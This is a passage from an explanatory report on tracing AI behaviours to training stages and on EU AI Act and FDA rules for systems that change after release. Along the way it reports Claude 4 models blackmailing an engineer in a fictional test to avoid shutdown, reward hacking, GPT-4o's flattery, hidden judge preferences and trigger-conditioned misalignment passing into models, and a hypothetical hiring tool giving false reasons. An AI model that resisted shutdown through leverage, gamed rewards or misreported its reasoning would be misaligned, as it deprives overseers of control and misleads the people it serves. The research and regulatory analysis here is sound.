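Preferences may also pass between models during reinforcement learning. In many training systems, a second model, called the judge, scores the answers of the model being trained. Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's hidden preference can pass to the trained model through these scores alone. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference in reward between judges, which is direct evidence that the scores carried the preference.

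It is less clear whether later training would remove such traits than whether it would remove emergent misalignment, because Van der Weijden and colleagues and Nief and colleagues tested their student models straight after fine-tuning, without further safety training. The wolf result does show that a trait can be present but almost undetectable when a test uses the wrong prompt.

### When two stages share the cause

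Sometimes a behaviour can't be attributed to a single training stage. Suppose a developer builds four versions of a model, one for each combination of ordinary or altered pre-training and ordinary or altered reinforcement learning. The rates of misbehaviour below are invented.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Altered reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pre-training** | 1% | 3% |
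| **Altered pre-training** | 2% | 20% |

Changing both stages raises misbehaviour by 19 points. Altered pre-training adds one point by itself and altered reinforcement learning adds two, which leaves 16 points that appear only when both are present. Statisticians call this an interaction:

interaction = 20 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 16

The measured effect of altered pre-training depends on which model the comparison starts from. It adds one percentage point to the ordinary model's rate but 17 points if reinforcement learning has also been altered, and both experiments are sound. In the model with both alterations, which has a rate of 20%, restoring ordinary pre-training would lower the rate by 17 points, and restoring ordinary reinforcement learning instead would lower it by 18. These reductions add up to 35 points, but the total rise was only 19, so they cannot be each stage's share of the rise.

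One convention, the Shapley value, averages each stage's contribution over the possible orders. It assigns nine points to pre-training, halfway between 1 and 17, and ten to reinforcement learning, halfway between 2 and 18. This may be a reasonable way to divide the total between the stages, but it does not identify a more fundamental cause. For prevention, it is more useful to know that fixing either stage would almost eliminate the behaviour.

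The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or as ratios. Altered pre-training doubles the rate and altered reinforcement learning triples it, so multiplying the two effects would predict 6%, well below the invented result of 20%. If the result had been exactly 6%, there would still have been an interaction of two percentage points, but none in terms of ratios.

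Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with a consequentialist view of ethics, which judges actions by their results. Neither the documents nor reward hacking alone substantially increased consequentialist reasoning, but the two together did. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning and found that they could adopt different values depending on documents they had been trained on earlier, a difference that the fine-tuning alone could not explain.

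Interactions may also explain some of the conflicting results on reward hacking, since the replications started from different models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted its later scores on individual questions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful misalignment, depending on how the training environment is designed.

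Testing every combination of changes for interactions takes twice as many versions of the model with each change added. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 versions, and ten changes would take 1,024.

### Making a behaviour possible, making it likely and triggering it

Tracing a behaviour to one stage is difficult partly because "cause" covers different kinds of contribution. An early stage may make a behaviour possible by supplying the knowledge or ability it requires. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from synthetic documents alone, but they did when the training prompt also described the tricks. The description made cheating possible, and the rewards then reinforced it. A researcher can test for this role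 by removing the stage and checking whether strong encouragement can still produce the behaviour.

Making a behaviour likely means raising its rate across a wide range of ordinary use. *Alignment Pretraining* reports the reverse effect. All four models could choose the bad action, but documents about well-behaved AI made that choice much rarer. Measuring such changes requires many varied prompts, because an average over a narrow set can miss a tendency tied to one subject.

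A trigger sets off a tendency the model already has. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The weights were the same in both conversations. Researchers can look for a trigger by keeping the model fixed and varying the prompt, the tools or the stored memory.

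A stage can play more than one of these roles, and triggers usually come from outside training. In the MJ Rathbun case, the rejected pull request was probably the trigger, regardless of what had made the agent combative. A model may therefore be prone to a behaviour for months before a prompt triggers it in use, and harmless behaviour in pre-release tests is weak evidence about how the model will respond to prompts that nobody tried.

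### From laboratory models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used small models, deliberately bad data or training tasks designed to permit cheating. They are good evidence that a mechanism exists, but the percentages they report do not apply to commercial products. A company would not knowingly fine-tune an assistant on thousands of insecure code samples, and it would normally add extensive safety training afterwards.

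Golechha and colleagues propose a useful standard for such artificial models. The behaviour should be likely in real systems and serious if it occurs, and the experimental training should resemble a plausible history of a real model. Reward hacking meets the training requirement fairly well, because commercial training does contain exploitable rewards, as Cursor discovered, and web text already discusses how to exploit them. A teacher model instructed to love pandas is a less convincing stand-in for a commercial model, although training on another model's output is routine.

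Anthropic has tried to trace a behaviour of its commercial Claude 4 models to a stage of training. In a fictional test, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that it had spread from other parts of training, or that gaps in safety training had left the models to fall back on tendencies from pre-training. They now think the third explanation is largely correct.

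As evidence, they note that nearly all of the relevant safety training consisted of chat without tools, while the test required an agent to act. They also found that better safety examples reduced the misbehaviour, as did stories about admirable AI added before fine-tuning. Alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that rewards created the problem. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied less to other characters.

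This explanation is well supported, but much of the evidence comes from what repaired the behaviour, and a repair does not always reveal the cause. Painkillers, for example, relieve headaches with many different causes. A stricter test would be to retrain Claude 4 with one original stage changed, but this would cost far more.

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models had a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It therefore mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. A feedback loop in training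 then spread the habit to other modes. Because the habit was concentrated in one personality, it was easier to trace than a more general change, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Outsiders can rarely run such investigations on commercial models. Each base model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train and was far smaller than the leading commercial models. Fine-tuning experiments need much less computing, but they still require the right starting checkpoint, the training data and the reward, which companies seldom publish. Systems that learn from their users pose a further problem, even for their makers. To find out how Composer would have developed under a different reward, Cursor would need to know how programmers would have responded to checkpoints it never released.

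## EU rules for high-risk systems that keep learning

Under the EU AI Act, a company that changes a high-risk system after release must determine whether it planned the change in advance and, if not, whether the change affects the system's compliance or purpose. It does not have to find out which stage of training produced a behaviour, which would usually be harder, but it does need to know exactly what it originally assessed.

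High-risk systems include many AI products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The list does not include writing code or general conversation, so Composer, ChatGPT and MJ Rathbun would not face these rules for the uses described so far. The rules would apply if a company supplied a version of any of them for ranking job applicants.

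### What counts as a substantial modification

Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. This checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 3(23) defines the later changes that call for a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording, which comes down to three questions:

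1. Did the change happen after the provider placed the system on the market or put it into service?
2. Did the initial conformity assessment fail to foresee or plan the change?
3. Does the change affect compliance with the requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

If all three answers are yes, the change is a substantial modification. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the existing customer keeps using it.

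*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text on the European Commission's website, treats the modified system as a new one. It also sets a lower threshold, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, while the article requires that compliance "is affected". If retraining makes a model slightly less accurate but leaves it comfortably above the required level, the provider could argue that compliance is unaffected, while a regulator could cite the recital and argue that the change may have affected it. The provider has the better argument, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override an article.

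Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the concept comes from EU product safety law. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Under the Commission's guide to product rules, software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unchanged. A second assessment could therefore cost much less than the first.

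### The exception for planned learning

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in detail in the technical documentation. The description must cover the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Under the recital, the provider must also have assessed the change.

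A useful plan would specify the data, the tests each new version must pass and the limits on how far performance may change. Stating only that "we retrain the model every month" would leave out the results of retraining. The Act does not specify how wide the limits may be, and Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment leaves fewer changes to reassess later. The provider of a hiring tool makes that choice without outside review, since Article 43(2) has it carry out the assessment itself, although an authority can ask for the documents afterwards.

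It is debatable whether periodic retraining counts as continuing to learn. The recital describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits online learning better than engineers training a new checkpoint each month. The engineers may not need the exception, however, because Article 3(23) already excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment from its definition of substantial modification.

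Neither route lowers the requirements. Article 15 requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and Article 20 requires a provider to act immediately if it has reason to think its system no longer complies. A provider can therefore follow its plan exactly and still have to withdraw or repair the system.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might rank graduates of one college too low. The employer then hires few of them and collects little evidence that they perform well, so the next retraining reinforces the low ranking. One remedy would be to interview some applicants regardless of their rank.

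The thumbs-up data that probably amplified GPT-4o's flattery created a similar loop, but it is uncertain whether flattery would count as biased output. The requirements for high-risk systems do not name flattery or deception. Some cases would still fall under the human oversight rules, which require that the people supervising a system can interpret its output correctly. For example, if retraining led a hiring tool to give false reasons for its rankings, the tool would clearly comply less well with those rules.

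### Four changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, because the purpose has moved from one listed use to another and the vendor never validated the system on the new data.

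Schnurr then describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open.

| Change | Who makes it | Reason to call it substantial | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for every advertised job | Retailer | The vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level shop jobs | Recruitment is still the same listed use |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Performance may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and the vendor may have planned for retraining |
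| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied the controls |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Accuracy may change significantly | The vendor may have planned for replacements |

Whether the first change creates a new purpose depends on how narrowly the vendor described its product. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including "the specific context and conditions of use". If the instructions limit the tool to entry-level shop jobs, ranking applicants for a senior finance post looks like a new purpose. If the vendor had written only "recruitment", the retailer could have used the tool for a much wider range of jobs without changing its purpose, but the vendor would have had to assess it for all of them.

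Routine retraining is the easiest case to plan for. If the vendor's documentation allows yearly retraining and sets limits on differences between groups, a retailer that stays within those limits has a good argument that the system has not been substantially modified. Without such a plan, even a small shift between groups raises the question of whether compliance is affected.

The scoring weights in the third case set how much importance the tool gives to each criterion, such as experience or qualifications. Changing them does not alter the weights inside the model. The vendor clearly foresaw that customers would use the controls, since it provided them, but it may not have tested every combination. A sensible reading would treat settings inside the tested range as planned and settings outside it as new. A vendor could enforce this by limiting the controls to the tested range.

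Replacing the model is harder to plan for, because the new model may not exist when the vendor does its first assessment. The exception for continued learning also fits this case badly, since the system has not learned anything. The vendor could instead specify tests that any replacement must pass and argue that it foresaw the replacement in that assessment. That argument is reasonable for accuracy, which the vendor can measure on the same applications before and after the change. It is weaker for behaviour that no test covers, such as a new model's tendency to favour applications written in its own style.

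A supplier may also change a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A hiring-tool vendor could use that agreement to require notice of every new checkpoint.

### When the customer becomes the provider

The retailer makes three of the four changes in the table. Under Article 25, if one of them is a substantial modification and the tool remains high-risk, the retailer becomes the provider and the vendor stops being the provider of that system. The retailer must then carry out a new conformity assessment and take on the provider's other duties.

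Under the amended Act, the vendor must help the retailer by providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A vendor that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may not know that its own role has changed.

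Article 25 also applies to anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't alter the chatbot. The outcome is less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and the HR department starts using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr gives this example and another, in which university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand.

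A low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers, but a high one would let an employer use a general assistant for most of what a hiring tool does without becoming a provider. There is also no original conformity assessment to compare these uses with, because the assistant was not high-risk when its maker released it.

### A planned update that disturbs other systems

The definition looks at one system at a time, which causes trouble when several systems depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four, each from a different vendor and each assessed separately:

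- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward, and sets tighter alarm thresholds for those whom A rates as high-risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A change plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification of A. But B and C now receive scores that differ from those their vendors used for validation.

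In an invented example, C treats any score from A above 6% as high-risk. The old version of A gave a patient 7%, and the new version gives 5%, so C relaxes its alarm thresholds for that patient. The 5% may be the better estimate of surgical risk, but C's vendor chose the 6% cut-off using the old scores, and nobody has checked whether the looser thresholds are safe. Any error in C's estimate then carries over into D's advice about discharge.

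Article 3(23) does not clearly require anyone to reassess the chain, because System A's change was planned and C's vendor has not changed C. Article 15(4) does require systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with other systems, and the hospital, as deployer, must monitor how each system operates. These duties could expose the problem, but probably only after patients had been affected. The hospital is the only party that sees the whole chain, so it is best placed to test B, C and D with A's new scores before accepting the update.

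The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems cover interconnected systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines may help to decide whether a chain of systems is high-risk, but they would not establish which vendor has to reassess the chain after an update.

### A fairness ratio that falls a little each month

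Gradual change can be just as hard to place. In this invented example, a vendor measures fairness by dividing the share of one group that reaches the shortlist by the share of another. If the shares are 45% and 50%, the ratio is 0.90. The vendor records 0.90 at the conformity assessment and sets 0.80 as the lowest acceptable value. (The Act itself sets no such number.) Each monthly retraining then lowers the ratio by 0.015:

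ratio after n retrainings = 0.90 − 0.015n

| Retraining | Ratio | Change from previous version | Change from assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 0.900 | – | – |
| 1st | 0.885 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| 4th | 0.840 | −0.015 | −0.060 |
| 6th | 0.810 | −0.015 | −0.090 |
| 7th | 0.795 | −0.015 | −0.105 |

The seventh retraining takes the ratio below the floor, although it changes the system no more than the first did. A rule that let the ratio fall by up to 0.02 from the previous version would never stop the drift, and the ratio would be 0.60 after 20 months. Limiting the total fall from the assessed version to 0.05 would stop the drift at the fourth retraining, well before the ratio reached the floor.

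Random variation makes the monthly comparison even less useful. If the vendor calculates each ratio from 10,000 new applicants in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two months is about ±0.04. A fall of 0.015 would be too small to distinguish from random variation, but the total fall of 0.105 would be clear. Running every version on the same fixed set of applications would reduce this variation, though the set would gradually become outdated.

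The wording of Article 3(23) favours the assessed version as the baseline, because it refers to the initial conformity assessment and does not mention the previous version. The legal consequences depend on the vendor's plan. If the plan allows monthly retraining as long as the ratio stays at or above 0.80, it covers the first six versions, and the seventh is a substantial modification. If the plan limits only the monthly change, to 0.02, it arguably covers all seven. The vendor would then avoid a new assessment but would still have to correct the seventh version, assuming that 0.80 is the minimum for compliance.

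Without a plan, the vendor could argue that each retraining is a separate change and that none has a substantial effect. Schnurr suggests periodic checks on accumulated updates as a safeguard.

The baseline can also move when a vendor reassesses the system. Suppose the vendor does this after the sixth retraining, adopts 0.81 as the new baseline and again allows a fall of 0.05. The ratio could then drop to 0.76 without breaking that rule. A vendor therefore needs a fixed minimum for the ratio as well as a limit on change.

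### When a changed system is still the same system

If a substantial modification creates a new system, the Act must assume some idea of what makes a system the same over time. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) tries to make that idea explicit with the example of an AI system that sorts patients in a hospital emergency department into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is substantially different and needs a full reassessment.

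Ferrario judges whether a system has persisted by comparing three things at two points in time: its purpose, the requirements that define its proper functioning, and how well it meets them. If all three are the same, it is still the same system. Comparing parts would not settle the dispute, since almost any retraining changes the weights. In the hospital example, the fairness constraints and explanations changed the requirements. Unless the provider had planned for this, the system is no longer the one the provider assessed, even though its accuracy is stable.

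This approach matches the Act fairly well. It explains why a system could remain the same system after the vendor replaces the model, and become a new one when a customer gives an unchanged model a new purpose. But the third condition is too strict if taken literally. The fairness ratio after the first retraining was 0.885 rather than 0.90, so the first month would already have produced a new system. Any improvement would also produce one.

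Allowing small differences creates another problem. Identity is transitive, so if the first version is the same system as the second, and the second the same as the third, then the first and third must also be the same. A tolerance of 0.02 doesn't guarantee this, because the ratios 0.90 and 0.885 are close enough, and so are 0.885 and 0.87, but 0.90 and 0.87 are not. A regulator avoids this problem by checking whether each version is still within the limits of the original assessment, which doesn't require neighbouring versions to count as the same system.

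Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time are the same system, and argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding this for stand-alone high-risk systems. In the example, the provider has sold licences to 12 healthcare institutions. If each copy learns from its own institution's patients, there may be 12 different systems a year later, and testing one may reveal little about the others. Ferrario would require each copy to have the same purpose, requirements and performance before evidence about one could count for another.

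### What to compare when an agent changes

The provider of a conventional model can save the assessed checkpoint and compare later ones with it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory, tools and permissions, which together with the weights make up its runtime state. If the documentation identifies only the model, inspectors may later find no change even though the agent now behaves very differently. The coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment, for example, behaved very differently once it could read its own earlier strategies.

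This is the basis for arguing that nobody can measure a substantial modification to an agent without first defining its runtime state. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, concluding that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They read "adaptiveness after deployment" in the Act's definition of an AI system as covering accumulated memory, so a provider could not dismiss such drift as mere use.

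The argument is right about explaining a change, but a provider can notice one without knowing what is in the agent's memory. It can give the agent the same tests every month and observe that the agent refuses fewer harmful requests. The provider cannot reproduce the result, find the cause or tell whether other customers' agents have changed in the same way unless it records the agent's state during the test. Investigators had this problem with MJ Rathbun because the history of its personality file was missing.

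A provider that records an agent's state still could not assess every possible state, because each customer's agent accumulates different memories and the number of combinations has no practical limit. A workable approach would be to restrict the tools an agent may use and the kinds of information it may store, then test frozen copies with different amounts of memory, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Providers could then at least tell when an agent had started doing something new.

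An agent can also take on a high-risk purpose that nobody chose for it. For example, a company might ask a general agent to reduce staff turnover, and the agent might begin scoring employees for promotion. Under Article 25, a party that modifies a system's purpose becomes its provider, but Schnurr considers this a poor fit for a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. The case for holding the employer responsible is stronger once it knows about the scores and uses them, but it is unclear under the Act who is responsible before then.

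### A/B tests and private previews

During an A/B test, it is hard to say whether a new version is still in development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Running a new hiring model on old applications in a laboratory is exempt, but using it to rank current job applicants is not.

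Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems on real people before release, under set conditions. The provider submits a plan to the national authority, and in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Testing that meets these conditions does not count as placing the system on the market.

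These rules suit a new product better than an update. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool already in use sends half of all applications to a new model. If the new model is a substantial modification, it counts as a new system, and the vendor needs either a conformity assessment or an approved test under Article 60. Otherwise, the vendor is still operating the system it has already assessed. But if the vendor is running this A/B test to find out how much the new model changes the results, it cannot know which rules apply until the test is over. Testing the new model on past applications first would give the vendor a reasonable estimate of the change without affecting any applicants.

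Private previews give selected business customers early access to a system. Because free supply can count as placing a system on the market, even a preview for one customer could qualify, as could posting an unreleased model on LMArena, a public site where people compare models' answers. Schnurr warns that a strict reading of "placing on the market" would discourage tests that help companies find risks, while a loose one would let them avoid the Act by calling a release a test.

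General-purpose models and systems outside the high-risk category have no equivalent of Article 60. If OpenAI repeated its April 2025 A/B test in the EU today, it could not apply for approval under that article. Nor would the test begin GPT-4o's deployment, because the model was already in public use. The update might still count as a new model, which the EU determines with a separate test based on computing power.

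The rule is clearest when a test affects real decisions. If an experimental model rejects a job applicant, that person loses a chance at the job even if the vendor calls it a test. For legal purposes, it makes sense to treat such a test as deployment unless it meets the conditions of Article 60.

### When the rules apply, and the missing guidelines

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the Act, postponed the requirements for listed uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

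Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of systems released before those dates only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and retrains it every month could therefore argue for years that no single update was significant. The choice of baseline then determines whether the requirements apply at all, as well as when the vendor must repeat an assessment.

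Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, although the last firm evidence is from June, when Schnurr described them as forthcoming. The draft guidelines it released on 19 May cover which systems are high-risk. Those drafts also missed a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

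Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Vendors designing hiring tools for 2027 must therefore set their own limits on how far a system may change, without knowing whether regulators will accept those limits.

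## US medical devices approved with a plan for later changes

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells the device. The plan lists the changes the maker intends to make and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The EU's exception for planned learning is similar, but the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own plan, whereas the FDA can refuse one.

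### The legal basis

Normally a maker must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, as retraining a diagnostic model easily can. In December 2022 Congress added an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change now needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

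Section 515C covers premarket approval, which applies to the riskiest devices, and the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The FDA also accepts plans through a third route to market, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device that have no predicate.

The law also requires a company that uses an existing device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with versions changed under the plan. Otherwise, a gradual decline in one device could lower the standard for the next. A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

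*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains how to write a plan. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and this current final version describes the same three-part plan. Like the 2024 text, the reissue includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Makers do not have to follow the guidance, but they must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. According to the 2024 text, departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

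### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends that the description include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. All of them must stay within the device's intended use.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out each change:

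1. The maker collects new data that represent the intended patients, and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model.
2. It retrains the parts of the model that the plan allows it to change. The plan also states what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
3. It tests the new version against criteria set in advance, and compares it with both the original device and the most recent version.
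4. It releases the update, tells users how performance has changed and monitors the device in use.

If a version fails its tests because of something in the plan, the maker must record the failure and may not release that version. The comparison with the original device guards against slow drift, such as the monthly fall in the hiring tool's fairness ratio.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows why this last step is needed, because changes that had seemed promising separately failed when combined.

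One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that set off the alarm, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The maker must show that the new version's sensitivity is above 87%. An estimate of 89% with a 95% confidence interval from 87.5% to 90.5% would pass. The same estimate with an interval from 86% to 92% would fail, because the test was too small to rule out a drop of more than three points. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the new version less likely to pass, whereas in the hiring tool's monthly comparisons it could hide a decline.

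### What the maker may change

The FDA's other examples, also hypothetical, show where a plan's coverage ends.

| Device | Change covered by the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Running on new smartphones with good enough cameras | Using a thermal camera, or selling a version directly to patients |
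| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube software | Retraining to raise sensitivity, or supporting more X-ray machines | Detecting air around the lung as well |

In the ventilator case, the maker retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. A reference standard is the best available method of establishing the right answer, such as the judgement of a group of clinicians. Because the standard has changed, the maker needs a new application, even though the plan covers the change to the model.

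In the monitor example, retraining gives the model an unplanned ability, and the maker needs a new application because it wants to advertise that ability. The example does not cover a maker that notices a new ability but does not mention it. This omission may matter little for a bedside monitor, but an unadvertised ability to help with cyberattacks could be the most dangerous thing about a general-purpose model.

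### Locked devices and devices that learn in hospitals

A locked model keeps the same weights while it is in use. The maker of a locked device can still update it by retraining the model elsewhere and releasing each new version locked, as Cursor does with its coding model, Composer. A device that learns while in use at the hospital, which is called online learning, changes without anyone approving each new version.

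In its guidance, the FDA classes an update as manual if a person has to review or decide something, and as automatic if software implements it alone. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates but warns that they add complexity. It suggests that makers set guardrails on how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying. None of the six worked examples in the guidance involves a device that updates itself.

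A plan must also state whether a change will be the same everywhere or differ between sites. If it will differ, the maker has to describe the local conditions that justify the difference, and the labelling should tell users about the version they have. Local changes do not have to be automatic. In the ventilator example, the maker itself retrains and tests the model, then installs it only at the sites it suits.

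A device that learns separately at each hospital is much harder to check. Suppose it should detect 90% of cases of a disease, and one hospital sees 50 patients with that disease in a year. The margin of error on the detection rate there would be about ±8 percentage points, compared with ±2 for a test on 1,000 patients with the disease. After a year, the hospital might not know that its version had become worse. Combining results from many hospitals would not solve this, because each hospital would be using a different model.

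One plan can cover many rounds of the same kind of retraining, so a product updated 144 times a month, like Cursor's Composer, would not need a separate application for each version. But frequent updates also give poor versions more chances to pass by luck. If all 144 versions were slightly too poor to release and each had a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, about seven would pass. Reusing the same test data makes this worse because developers gradually learn what scores well, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent that.

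### Fibresolve's update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The paper uses older names for the plan's contents, calling the allowed types of change "pre-specifications" and the method for developing and testing them the "algorithm change protocol".

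The maker had to retrain the model and test it on patients whose data it had not used for training. The new version then had to meet these limits:

- Its overall sensitivity had to meet the statistical target set for the original device.
- Its overall specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies, also had to meet the original target.
- Its performance in subgroups of patients had to be no worse than the previous version's, within an accepted margin.

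Every retrained version of Fibresolve must meet the same overall targets, but it could still perform worse than the first version. For example, if the target had been 70% and the original device had scored 80%, a later version could score several points lower and still pass.

The subgroup limit compares each version with the previous one, so it has the same weakness as a monthly limit on the hiring tool. Small losses for one group of patients could add up while the overall results stayed above target. Comparing each version with the original as well, as the FDA now recommends, would reveal that decline.

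### How many devices have a plan

The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. There appears to be no public count of how many have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) in 2024, 15 of them in radiology. The FDA issued its final guidance in December of that year, so the share may have risen since.

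There also appears to be no public count of devices that learn continuously in use. They are probably rare, since the FDA's 2024 text still described automatic updates as an evolving area. A maker can obtain a plan and never use it, so the count of plans is a poor measure of what happens in practice.

There is even less evidence on the quality of the plans. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each change must reach, but makers can withhold trade secrets. The 2024 study found gaps in the summaries generally, with only 77 of the 168 giving any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 covering race or ethnicity. If a summary omits this information, outsiders cannot judge whether the maker's tests represent the patients who will depend on the updated device.

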